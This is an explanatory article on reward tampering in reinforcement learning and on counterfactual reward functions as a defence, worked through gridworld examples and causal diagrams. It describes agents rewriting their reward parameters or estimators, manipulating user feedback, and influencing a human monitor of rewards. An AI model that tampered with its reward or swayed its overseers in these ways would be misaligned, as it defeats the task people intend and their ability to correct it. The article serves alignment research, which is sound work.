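# Counterfactual reward functions as a defence against reward tampering

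## What is reward tampering, and why would an agent do it?

Reward tampering happens when an AI system raises its reward by interfering with how the reward is computed instead of doing the task the reward stands for. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. One of several proposed defences, the counterfactual reward function, scores the system's real behaviour with the reward function that would have been in place had the system followed a fixed, harmless rule for choosing actions. Whether this helps depends on how an agent comes to benefit from tampering.

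### Reinforcement learning and its two reward functions

A reinforcement learning problem has two parts, an agent and an environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Through trial and error, the agent learns which actions lead to the largest total reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, which needs labelled examples. In a board game, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, a state is a board position and an action is a move. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

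The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s) that assigns a number to each state. Many versions add a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task. A chess program might get no reward until the game ends, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. A self-driving car might get a positive reward for arriving and negative rewards for breaking traffic rules.

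In this model the reward function is fixed, like the rules of chess. But in a working system, a program, a person, or a model trained on people's feedback has to compute the reward. All of these are part of the same world as the agent, and an agent with enough influence over that world could alter them. *REALab* (2020), a DeepMind paper on tampering, calls the common assumption that this cannot happen "secure feedback".

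*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019; revised in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna) drops that assumption and distinguishes two reward functions. The implemented reward function computes the agent's reward at a given time. The intended reward function would reward the task the user really wants done, and the agent never observes this function directly. A reward parameter Θₜ determines the implemented function at time t, so an agent in state Sₜ receives the observed reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Replacing Θₜ with the intended parameter Θ* gives the intended reward R(Sₜ; Θ*). The parameter Θₜ has a time subscript because the implemented function can change while the agent is running. Users may change it on purpose to correct a mistake, and the agent may also change it.

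Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) gave each of their nine test environments a performance function alongside the usual reward function, so the gap between the two can be measured. The agent sees only the reward. Outside test environments, nobody has a performance function available. According to the notes to DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the published code for these environments, it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for.

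### Gaming, function tampering and input tampering

Reward hacking commonly means collecting reward without doing the intended task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that the model cards of recent frontier language models report it. The term covers several different problems, and the counterfactual reward function is a remedy for only one of them.

An agent can exploit a badly written reward function without changing it. Everitt and Hutter, following earlier work, call this reward gaming. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training in which a program checks a model's answers, contains a clear example. A language model gets six digits and a table that turns each digit into a pair of digits, and it has to write out the resulting twelve. The checking program was written to compare only the last two digits with the correct answer, so an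 output with the first ten wrong and the last two right gets the same reward as a perfect one, without any change to the program. Human judges leave similar gaps. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of a rater who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses key points.

Reward function tampering means changing the implemented reward function, or the feedback that trains it, in ways its designers assumed would not happen. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and Hutter point out that an intelligent agent could use the bug to maximise the score directly. They call this example "half-real" because the bug exists but the agent is hypothetical. Their fully real example is a set of experiments from the 1950s, in which rats with an electrode in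 the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. If a reward function learns from user feedback, an agent might also prevent the user from giving feedback, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward without benefiting the user.

In input tampering, the agent feeds the reward function false information about the state of the world but leaves the function itself unchanged. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stop driving. The function is still right to reward arrival, but the position data it receives is false, so input tampering needs separate remedies.

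More recent work, such as *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), still uses this division, but its borders are less sharp than the names suggest. Everitt and Hutter treat input tampering as a variety of gaming in which a doctored input makes the reward function produce the wrong reward. Not every influence on the reward function or its inputs counts as tampering. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, and when a user corrects a reward function after watching the agent blunder, the agent's behaviour has affected that function. Designers expect both. A change counts as tampering when it falls outside what they allowed for, so identifying it can require knowing what the designers intended as well as what the agent did.

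### Why a standard agent would tamper

A standard reinforcement learning agent chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. If it plans with a predictive model of its environment, it predicts the rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ) that would follow from each possible policy and adds them up. Reward counts the same in this sum whether it comes from a better state Sₜ or from a parameter Θₜ that assigns higher rewards. An action can therefore score well just because the model predicts that it will change the parameter in this way.

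*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a short proof that tampering can earn an agent more reward than legitimate behaviour. Suppose the agent has an action, REWIRE, after which every reward equals a constant r̄. With discount factor γ, the total is r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1 − γ). If no legitimate reward is larger than r_max, an agent that never tampers can collect at most r_max / (1 − γ). Rewiring therefore yields more whenever r̄ is larger than r_max. The paper makes the stronger assumption that r̄/2 exceeds every legitimate reward.

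The argument depends on that assumption. Everitt and Hutter note an exception to their version of the claim. An agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. Few useful tasks have such a reward function, since one that gives the same reward everywhere cannot guide behaviour. So the motive is common, though its strength depends on the environment and on how much the agent would give up to reach the reward function.

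### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and Hutter draw each agent design as a causal influence diagram to find out which designs give an agent this motive. The diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and rewards, with arrows that show what can cause what and what the agent knows when it acts. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, and the causal kind combines them with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering among the safety problems that researchers have modelled with frameworks of this kind.

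Square nodes are decisions, here the agent's actions. Round nodes are chance events, which cover everything else in the environment. Diamond nodes are utilities, whose sum the agent tries to maximise. In reinforcement learning, these are the rewards. A solid arrow into a chance or reward node marks causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node marks information, and the agent can base a decision only on nodes with arrows into that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

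An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that raises the reward it optimises. The agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains from doing so only if a reward lies further downstream. An instrumental goal must therefore lie on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning a path that follows the arrows forward.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) applies this rule to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns its reward from clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. Because these changed opinions lie on a path from decision to reward, the system may have a reason to shift them, for example with posts that stir strong emotions. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, and the system might earn more reward if they were different, but they cannot be an instrumental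 goal because no arrow runs to them from the system's decision.

The exact definition compares two expected rewards. The first is the reward the agent expects under an optimal policy. The second is the reward it would expect if the event X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything that does not pass through X stayed as the actual decision left it. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the agent has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive on X. The path rule follows from this definition. If no path leads from the decision to X, substituting d leaves X unchanged. If no path leads from X to a reward, X may change but the reward does not. In both cases the two expected rewards are equal, for any probabilities and any reward values.

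When a path does exist, the result is much weaker. Everitt and colleagues prove only that some model with the same graph contains the incentive, and the designer's environment may be a different model with that graph. For example, if an episode ends before the agent could alter its reward function and benefit from the change, the path is still in the diagram, but the agent gains nothing by tampering. A causal influence diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal, but it cannot prove that one exists or measure how strong the incentive would be.

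Ruling out an incentive to tamper depends on two conditions. First, the theorem covers a single decision, so for an agent that acts many times, the analyst must either treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision or fix the policies for later actions beforehand. Second, the graph must include every way the agent can reach its reward function. If the designer has overlooked one, the graph lacks an arrow and wrongly rules out the incentive.

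### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a gridworld, a small chessboard-like environment in which the agent moves from tile to tile. The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, which the agent can push. The user wants the diamond in a marked goal area and the rocks kept out, so the intended reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward comes from a formula with two parameters:

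Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid, and the agent flips a parameter by walking onto its tile. These tiles represent the computer that runs the reward program, which for any real robot is somewhere in its surroundings. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it resets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. In the 2021 version, the implemented function initially wrongly rewards rocks and not diamonds, so the user has something to correct.

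Once the objects are in place, the formula gives these rewards for three courses of action:

| What the agent does | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the parameters alone and brings in both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user tile and brings in the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 and brings in all three objects | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

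Pushing the rocks into the goal area under the initial settings is reward gaming, because the agent exploits a faulty reward function without changing it. Visiting the user tile changes the implemented function, as visiting a parameter tile does, but this change is legitimate because the designers put the user tile there for that purpose. The standard agent instead uses the parameter tiles to set both parameters to +1, then pushes all three objects into the goal area. It collects a reward of 3 per step until the episode ends, so in a long episode the extra reward soon outweighs the time spent on the extra walking. An agent that did nothing would have been better for the user, with an intended reward of 0.

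An agent that can change its reward function may have an incentive to do so even when the function starts out correct. In the version of the game that DeepMind released as code, there are three rocks, one diamond and no user tile, and the parameters match the user's wishes from the start. An agent that leaves the parameters alone earns 1 per step for the diamond. If it flips the rock parameter and gets all four objects into the goal area, it earns 4 per step, while the intended reward falls to −2.

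*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an experiment on a related grid where the agent can change the rules by pushing words around. A standard agent quickly learned to get more reward by tampering. Judged by reward, it looked better than an agent built to avoid tampering, and only a count of the diamonds showed that it was doing much worse at the task. This small experiment shows that ordinary training can lead an agent to tamper when tampering is easy, but it doesn't show how often that happens in larger systems.

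In the causal influence diagram for the gridworld, the full state splits into two chance nodes at each time step. Sₜ holds the positions of the agent and the objects, and Θₜ holds the two reward parameters. Both have arrows into the reward Rₜ. The intended parameter Θ* is also a node, with arrows into the implemented parameters, because users set the reward function with their own wishes in mind. The agent's first action, A₁, can affect the reward R₂ along two paths. In A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent moves an object, and the new position changes the reward. This is how the designers want the agent to earn reward. In A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, the agent steps on a parameter tile, which flips the parameter, and the same arrangement of rocks and diamonds now gives a different reward. Because Θ₂ lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, changing it can be an instrumental goal. The diagram alone cannot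 establish that the agent has a motive to do so, but the numbers in the table show that it does.

Designers could try to cut the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ by isolating or encrypting the reward function. Everitt and Hutter do not expect this to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They focus instead on the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂. If the reward the agent maximises no longer depends on the parameter it can flip, the path is broken even if the agent can still reach the tile.

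## What does an agent with a counterfactual reward function optimise?

An agent cannot gain by trying to change its reward function if something outside its control determines that function. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, illustrated this in 2017 with a sheet of paper. Suppose the agent's reward function is whatever someone wrote on the paper an hour ago. The agent may have to search for the paper or question the writer, but nothing it does now can change what that person wrote. Crossing out the text and writing something else would only destroy evidence of what the reward function is.

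Now suppose the reward function is whatever will be on the paper an hour from now. The agent can write down a reward function that is easy to satisfy. *Simplified explanation of stratification*, one of Armstrong's posts on the subject, illustrates this with two candidate functions, u and v. One will usually be easier to maximise, so an agent that can overwrite the paper will usually write that one.

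Armstrong's remedy is to define the reward function as whatever would have been on the paper in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. This definition also refers to the future, but the agent cannot manipulate it, because the agent is never switched on in the hypothetical. The real paper matters only as evidence of what people would have written, and an agent that can work that out early no longer needs the paper. Unlike the hour-old note, this definition also lets people change their minds. If they would have replaced their first choice without any prompting from the agent, the later choice counts.

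### The objective

The counterfactual reward function replaces the absent agent with the safe policy, π_safe. This is a fixed rule of behaviour that nobody has optimised and that should have little effect on how the user sets the reward function. Doing nothing is one such rule, and walking up to the user and waiting there is another. For an episode of m time steps, Everitt and Hutter have the agent maximise this quantity:

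V(π) = E[ R(S₁; Θ̃₁) + R(S₂; Θ̃₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ̃ₘ) ]

Here π is a policy the agent could follow and V(π) is the value of following it. Sₜ is the state the real world reaches at time t under π. Θ̃ₜ is the reward parameter that would have been in place at time t if the agent had followed π_safe from the start, and the tilde marks it as counterfactual. As before, R turns a state and a parameter into a reward. E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over everything the agent is uncertain about.

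A standard agent maximises the same sum, except with Θₜ in place of Θ̃ₜ. With Θ̃ₜ, R still scores the states that the agent actually brings about, but it uses the reward parameters that would have arisen if the agent had followed π_safe.

The agent does not follow π_safe and gets no reward for resembling it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that behaves quite unlike its safe policy. The robot stands at the entrance of a concert venue and gives wristbands to people over 18. Later it works at the bar, where it gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without. It also loses 1 each time it asks a person for ID. If it gives out a wristband wrongly, there is a 1% chance that human staff will notice, correct the mistake and penalise the robot by 1.

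A robot that maximises this reward gives everybody a wristband. When it gives one to a 16-year-old, it sells a drink 99% of the time and is penalised 1% of the time, for an average reward of 0.98. To fix this, Armstrong and O'Rourke base the reward on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID. Under that safe policy, only adults get wristbands, so selling a drink now earns 1 if the customer is an adult and −1 otherwise, whether or not the customer is actually wearing a wristband.

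With this reward, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults, but it never checks anyone's ID. A person's looks correctly indicate their age two times out of three, so serving someone who looks adult earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average, while an ID check reduces the reward by 1. The safe policy would be a bad way to run the door, averaging −1 under the original reward, but it is used only to determine what the wristbands would have been.

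### Two histories with the same user

A causal influence diagram for this agent has to show both histories. Everitt and Hutter use a twin network, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994 for answering counterfactual questions. Most nodes appear twice. One half of the graph contains the real states Sₜ, the real actions Aₜ and the implemented parameters Θₜ, and the other half contains their counterparts under π_safe, S̃ₜ, Ãₜ and Θ̃ₜ. Each reward node Rₜ connects the two halves, with one arrow from the real state Sₜ and another from the counterfactual parameter Θ̃ₜ.

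The halves also share background causes, which are facts that the agent's choice of policy does not affect. The two histories start from the same state and involve the same user, with the same intended reward parameter Θ*. The agent can therefore learn about the counterfactual history by observing the real one.

For example, suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. It then sees the user set the reward function to favour diamonds, without interference. The imagined user is the same person, so the agent should now expect that person to favour diamonds under π_safe as well. If the agent instead simulated a new user from scratch, the imagined user would still want rocks half the time, and the agent would have learned nothing about Θ̃ from the observation.

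### How the agent computes the value of a policy

Everitt and Hutter give pseudo-code for an agent that plans with a predictive model. At each time step, the agent evaluates every candidate policy π as follows:

1. It simulates the rest of the real history under π, sampling future states, actions and implemented reward functions from its model.
2. It takes the whole real history, both the part that has happened and the part it has just simulated, and uses Bayes' rule to draw a plausible value for the hidden parameter Θ*.
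3. It returns to the first state of the episode and, using that value of Θ*, simulates the reward parameters Θ̃₁, …, Θ̃ₘ that would have followed under π_safe.
4. It scores the real states from step 1 with the parameters from step 3, adding up R(Sᵢ; Θ̃ᵢ) over the time steps that remain.

A single run depends on chance, so the agent should repeat these steps many times for each candidate policy and average the scores. It then takes the action that the policy with the highest average score specifies.

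The implemented parameters Θₜ appear in the simulation and in the inference but not in the score. The agent treats them as evidence about the user, as it treated the sheet of paper. The counterfactual simulation starts at the beginning of the episode, so if the agent flipped a reward parameter ten steps ago, perhaps by accident, the flip is part of the real history but not of the history that supplies Θ̃.

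The pseudo-code simplifies the twin network by carrying only the first state and Θ* over from the real history to the counterfactual one. If the user's settings also depend on something else, such as whether the user came to work that day, the simulation samples that fact again, whereas a full twin network would keep it the same in both halves. Everitt and Hutter mention that structural causal models allow a more compact description. These models represent such background facts explicitly.

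Planning takes more computation for this agent than for a standard one. A standard planner simulates one history per run, but this agent simulates two and has to infer the user's wishes in between. The number of possible policies also grows very quickly with the length of the episode, so the pseudo-code defines what the agent should compute but is impractical to run on large problems.

### Rocks and diamonds again

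In the gridworld with a user tile, the implemented reward function starts out wrong, with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Everitt and Hutter assume the agent has already explored the grid and learned how the user updates the parameters. They choose a π_safe that goes to the user tile, directly below the agent's starting tile, and stays there. Under π_safe, the user therefore corrects the function after one step. From then on, Θ̃ gives +1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock. The faulty settings apply only at the first time step, when the goal area is still empty, so they don't affect the score.

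The table gives the reward per time step for different sets of objects in the goal area. The three middle columns show the observed reward under different settings of the implemented function, and the last column shows the reward the agent maximises.

| Objects in the goal area | Observed reward, initial settings (diamond −1, rock +1) | Observed reward, both parameters at +1 | Observed reward after a visit to the user (diamond +1, rock −1) | Counterfactual reward, whatever the settings |
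|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

The standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects 3 per step by bringing in all three objects. The agent with a counterfactual reward function would earn a total of −1 per step for bringing in all three, whether or not it had flipped the parameters. It does best by bringing in the diamond and leaving the rocks outside, which earns 1 per step and is what the user wants.

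This agent may even act in ways that the implemented reward function penalises. Suppose it walks around the user tile and brings in the diamond while the faulty settings are still in place. The implemented function then gives it −1 per step, but the agent continues because it is maximising the sum of rewards under Θ̃, where the diamond earns 1.

The counterfactual function matches the intended one in this example because π_safe goes to the user, who sets the parameters correctly. If π_safe stood still on the starting tile, the user would never correct the function, and Θ̃ would keep the faulty initial values. The agent would then still have no reason to use the parameter tiles, but it would bring in the two rocks, which earns 2 per step under the counterfactual function and −2 under the intended one.

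In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter work out a smaller example that involves chance. The reward now depends on feedback about what to collect. At the first of three time steps, an expert truthfully tells the agent that the user wants diamonds. The agent then acts twice. It can try to collect a rock, which always works, try to collect a diamond, which works a quarter of the time, or ask a fool, who always answers "rock". The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it has just collected the thing named in the most recent feedback.

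An agent that tries for a diamond twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The standard agent instead asks the fool and then collects a rock, for a certain reward of 1. With a counterfactual reward function, the same plan earns 0. The agent still hears the fool say "rock", but as long as π_safe does not visit the fool, the most recent feedback in the counterfactual history is the expert's "diamond". Trying for a diamond twice is still worth 0.5, so the agent prefers it even though each attempt will probably fail.

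### Where the idea came from

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) traces the use of hypothetical situations in an AI's goal to two proposals from 2014. Nick Bostrom suggested keeping an AI's goal in a hidden envelope, so that the AI would have to reason about what it would see if it could look inside. Paul Christiano described agents that choose actions a person would approve of after long thought, although most likely nobody will ever do that thinking.

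Armstrong arrived at the counterfactual reward function through "indifference" methods. These adjust an agent's reward so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing some event, such as people switching it off or giving it a new goal. Some add a compensatory reward, so that the agent expects the same total whichever goal people choose. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) uses a lottery to show how an agent could exploit these rewards.

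In Armstrong's example, people will choose one of two utility functions for an AI, u or v, with even odds. (A utility function here does the same job as a reward function.) The AI has a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can spend the money to raise the chosen function's value to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. The AI can also influence the choice, and it arranges for people to choose u if and only if the ticket wins, so u is worth 1 whenever they choose it. Suppose a scheme compensates the AI for getting v by topping up its utility to what u would have been worth if people had chosen it. The AI's expected utility is then 1, although its chance of winning the lottery is no better than before.

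Armstrong's alternative, "stratified indifference", sorts the possible outcomes by what people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. The value of an action is then:

P(people would have chosen u) × (expected value of u) + P(people would have chosen v) × (expected value of v)

This is the counterfactual objective for just two reward functions. If the AI leaves people's choice alone in the lottery example, u has an expected value of 0.1 and v of 0.55, for an average of 0.325. If it ties the choice to the lottery, the ticket sometimes wins when people would have chosen v, and the AI spends the winnings on u. The expected value of v then drops to 0.5 and the average to 0.3, so the AI no longer gains by tying the choice to the lottery. Armstrong called the result "a kind of counterfactual agent" because its objective depends on what people would have chosen,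 not on what they do choose.

*The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference* describes a case in which doing nothing always leaves people with the utility function that turns out to be worth 0. Another action would make the chosen function worth 1 without affecting which one people choose. Armstrong concluded from such cases that stratified indifference, the early version of the idea, did not always work. In June 2017 Armstrong restated the idea in terms of agents that learn their reward function, and that December Armstrong and O'Rourke defined it formally as the "policy counterfactual". By then the default was a whole policy instead of a single action, as a reader had suggested in the comments on *Simplified explanation of stratification*.

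Everitt and Hutter adapted the idea in 2018 to systems that learn a reward function from training data. Their agent simulates its future under a candidate policy and, separately, the training data it would have received under a default policy. A reward predictor trained on the default-policy data then scores the simulated future. They saw this as a compromise between two simpler designs. Training the predictor only on past data ignores corrections the agent can already foresee, while training it on the data the agent expects to generate gives the agent a reason to corrupt that data.

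Their 2019 paper on reward tampering replaced the 2018 report and still focused on feedback, as in the example with the expert and the fool. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) presented a counterfactual method for putting any reward-learning process beyond the agent's influence. The 2021 version of the reward tampering paper gave the objective its present form, in which the counterfactual quantity is the implemented reward function itself.

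*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a similar comparison to define influence on a reward function. Its baseline is the "natural" course the reward function would take if the agent did nothing. An agent has an incentive to influence the reward function towards a particular version if that version is the most likely final one under any optimal policy but not under the baseline. The standard agent in the gridworld has such an incentive, because its best policy ends with both parameters at +1, whereas the diamond parameter would stay at −1 if the agent did nothing.

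## Why does this remove the reason to tamper, and on what assumptions?

Everitt and Hutter claim (Claim 5) that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal an agent with a counterfactual reward function can have for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about its counterfactual counterpart. The agent may want the real parameters Θₜ to be more informative about Θ̃ₜ, but it has no reason to want a Θₜ that merely assigns higher rewards.

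### The path argument

In an episode with three time steps, the agent chooses two actions, A₁ and A₂, and neither can influence the counterfactual parameters. The arrows into Θ̃₂ come from the first counterfactual state, parameter and action, and from the user's wishes, Θ*. The counterfactual action comes from the safe policy, and everything else precedes the agent's first action.

The agent can still change the implemented parameter Θ₂ by stepping on a tile. But R₂ now depends on S₂ and Θ̃₂, so the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, which gave the standard agent a reason to tamper, no longer exists. The only arrows leaving Θ₂ are one to Θ₃, which has no arrow into a reward either, and a dotted one to A₂, because the agent can see the parameters before it acts again. A change to Θ₂ can therefore affect the reward only through the agent's own later action, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

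An agent can still benefit from influencing something that affects its reward only through its own decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system's only evidence about the user's physical activity is the step count from a fitness tracker. More activity would improve fitness directly, so the system would benefit from it. The step count affects fitness only through the system's recommendation, so the system would benefit from a firmware update that made the tracker more accurate, but not from fake steps, which would make the recommendation worse.

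The parameter Θ₂ is in the same position as the step count. It carries information about the reward because the user's wishes, Θ*, shape both histories (Θ₂ ← Θ* → Θ̃₃ → R₃). If the agent already knew Θ*, and the two histories shared nothing else of importance, Θ₂ would give it no further information about the reward. An agent that flips a tile also learns nothing from the new setting, because it knows that it chose the setting itself. The agent still has the goal of learning more about the user, which can lead to harmful behaviour.

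The rule from the fitness example covers a single decision, but Claim 5 needs at least two, one to change Θ₂ and another to respond to the change. Everitt and Hutter give no separate proof for several decisions, but a simple comparison supports the claim. If the agent makes the same moves in two copies of the grid, one with a working parameter tile and one with a dead tile, the objects end up in the same places and Θ̃ is the same, so the score is the same too. The scores can differ only if the flip changes what the agent later observes, and so which moves it chooses. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues prove a related property with algebra instead of diagrams.

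Armstrong's counterfactual oracle (2017) separates incentive from ability in a similar way. Suppose people ask a question-answering system for next week's price of a stock. If they trade on the answer, their trades can make it come true, so a system rewarded for accuracy may have a reason to influence the market. Armstrong proposes tossing a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with the actual price and gives a reward of 1 or −1. Everitt and colleagues point out that the system can influence the world only when it has nothing to gain from doing so. Similarly, an agent with a counterfactual reward function can change Θ but gains nothing from its value, because its reward depends on Θ̃, which it cannot change.

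It is less obvious than the diagram suggests that Θ̃ is beyond the agent's influence. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, note that a counterfactual about a random future event is independent of anything the agent decides now, but they find it unclear whether the same is true of a counterfactual about the agent's own policy. For example, a user might predict the agent's policy, perhaps by running a copy of it, and set the reward function in response. Designers would then have to decide whether the counterfactual user makes the same prediction or a new one based on π_safe. If the prediction stays the same, Θ̃ depends on the agent's real policy.

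### When the implemented function is not private

The path argument also depends on the arrows that the diagram leaves out, because leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable does not directly affect another. One such assumption is that the implemented reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and Hutter give an example where this assumption fails. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate.

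Any developer who monitors rewards and steps in when they look wrong creates the same problem. Suppose an engineer in the gridworld watches the observed reward and empties the goal area whenever it turns negative. Under the faulty initial settings, a diamond in the goal area gives an observed reward of −1, so the engineer removes it. If the agent first flips the diamond parameter to +1, the observed reward is 1, the engineer leaves the diamond alone, and the agent collects a reward of 1 per step under Θ̃. The new path, A₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃, runs through the engineer rather than through a later action of the agent. Here the flip matches the user's wishes, but the agent makes it to influence the engineer, and with a different engineer it could gain from a change that the user does not want.

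*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a more general method that does not need the privacy assumption. Designers mark part of the environment as "delicate", meaning the agent should not use it as a means to an end. The agent then judges its actions in a model where the delicate part develops as it would have under some default behaviour. The counterfactual reward function is the special case in which the delicate part is the reward function and only the reward depends on it. In the general version, the simulated engineer also reacts to the counterfactual function, so the agent again gains nothing by flipping the tile.

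Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. The new agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it expects no benefit from pushing and takes the long route. It has no incentive to move the person even though the person's position is not private, since it determines which routes are open.

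This protection requires the agent to plan with a forecast that its designers know is wrong. In the engineer example, the agent would assume that the engineer sees a reward of 1 for the diamond, as would happen under π_safe. The real engineer sees −1 and takes the diamond away, which the agent has not planned for.

### When it reveals facts about the world, or affects the reward directly

The implemented reward function must also be uninformative about how the world works. In symbols:

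P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Θ₁, …, Θₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

The defence assumes that once the agent knows the current state and its own action, the past and present reward parameters don't help it predict the next state. Everitt and Hutter note that this fails if the user's reaction to a changed reward function reveals something useful. Suppose the user knows when a gate to the goal area will close and corrects a wrong parameter only if the agent still has time to benefit. An agent that doesn't know the closing time could flip a parameter and wait to see whether the user corrects it. The user's response would give the agent information about the closing time, whatever value the parameter ends up with. Θ₂ still affects the reward through the agent's later action, but the agent is now looking for information about the gate rather than about Θ̃.

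This condition is hard to meet. If the agent is uncertain about how its environment works, the unknown facts must not influence the user's settings or share a cause with them. But people often choose rewards because of what they know about the world. A user might penalise entering a room because its floor is weak, and an agent that reads this penalty learns something about the floor. This is harmless in itself, but it gives the agent a reason to tamper if it can learn more by changing the reward function than by leaving it alone.

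People's wishes also shape their surroundings, but the diagram has no arrow for this. Everitt and Hutter cite a method by Shah and colleagues that uses the state of the world around people to infer what they want. That method relies on the connection that the assumption rules out.

The last of the three assumptions is that rewards are state-based. The reward at time t may depend on the state Sₜ, but not on which parameters are actually in place at that time. The notation R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ) reflects this by leaving out the real parameters Θₜ.

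Designers could break this assumption while trying to prevent tampering. Suppose they add a penalty of 5 per step whenever the implemented parameters differ from their initial values, and the counterfactual function contains the same penalty. The reward then depends directly on Θₜ, which restores the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ and gives the agent a reason to keep the initial parameters. In the gridworld with a user tile, those parameters are wrong and a visit to the user would correct them, so the agent walks around the user to avoid the penalty.

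Everitt and Hutter expect that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions, and they recommend judging each case separately. Even where an assumption fails, the agent may have no motive to tamper. In the gate example, an agent that already knew the closing time would have no reason to run the experiment.

### Tampering with the estimator

The agent's own software estimates Θ̃ on a computer that the agent might be able to reach. If the agent could rewrite the estimator to return +1 for every object, it would have a new way to tamper with its reward, as the standard agent did with the parameter tiles.

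Claim 5 does not cover changes to the estimator, because its diagram has no node for the estimator. Armstrong's post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* likewise describes the agent as having "a fixed process" for estimating its reward function. Suppose the process can change, and let Lₜ be the estimator in use at time t. If the agent maximises the rewards that each future estimator will compute, there is a path A₁ → L₂ → R₂, so rewriting the estimator can be an instrumental goal.

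Everitt and Hutter say in a footnote that the agent should maximise the predicted output of its current learning process, Lₜ. At time t, the agent applies Lₜ to every future it imagines, including those in which it has replaced the estimator. Since Lₜ is already in place when the agent chooses Aₜ, nothing the agent does from then on can affect the evaluation.

For example, suppose the agent considers rewriting the estimator and then bringing in all three objects. The current estimator evaluates this imagined history and still gives +1 for the diamond and −1 for each rock, so the plan scores −1 per step, compared with 1 for bringing in only the diamond. The rewritten estimator would give 3 per step, but the agent does not use it to choose a plan.

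The agent has to hold the estimation process fixed, not its latest estimate. This means running the current estimator again on each imagined history, using whatever the user does in that history. Everitt and Hutter warn against computing a best guess of the reward function from past data and scoring all imagined futures with it. An agent built that way would ignore anything it could expect to learn later. Their warning is about a related design that infers the intended reward function directly, but it applies here too.

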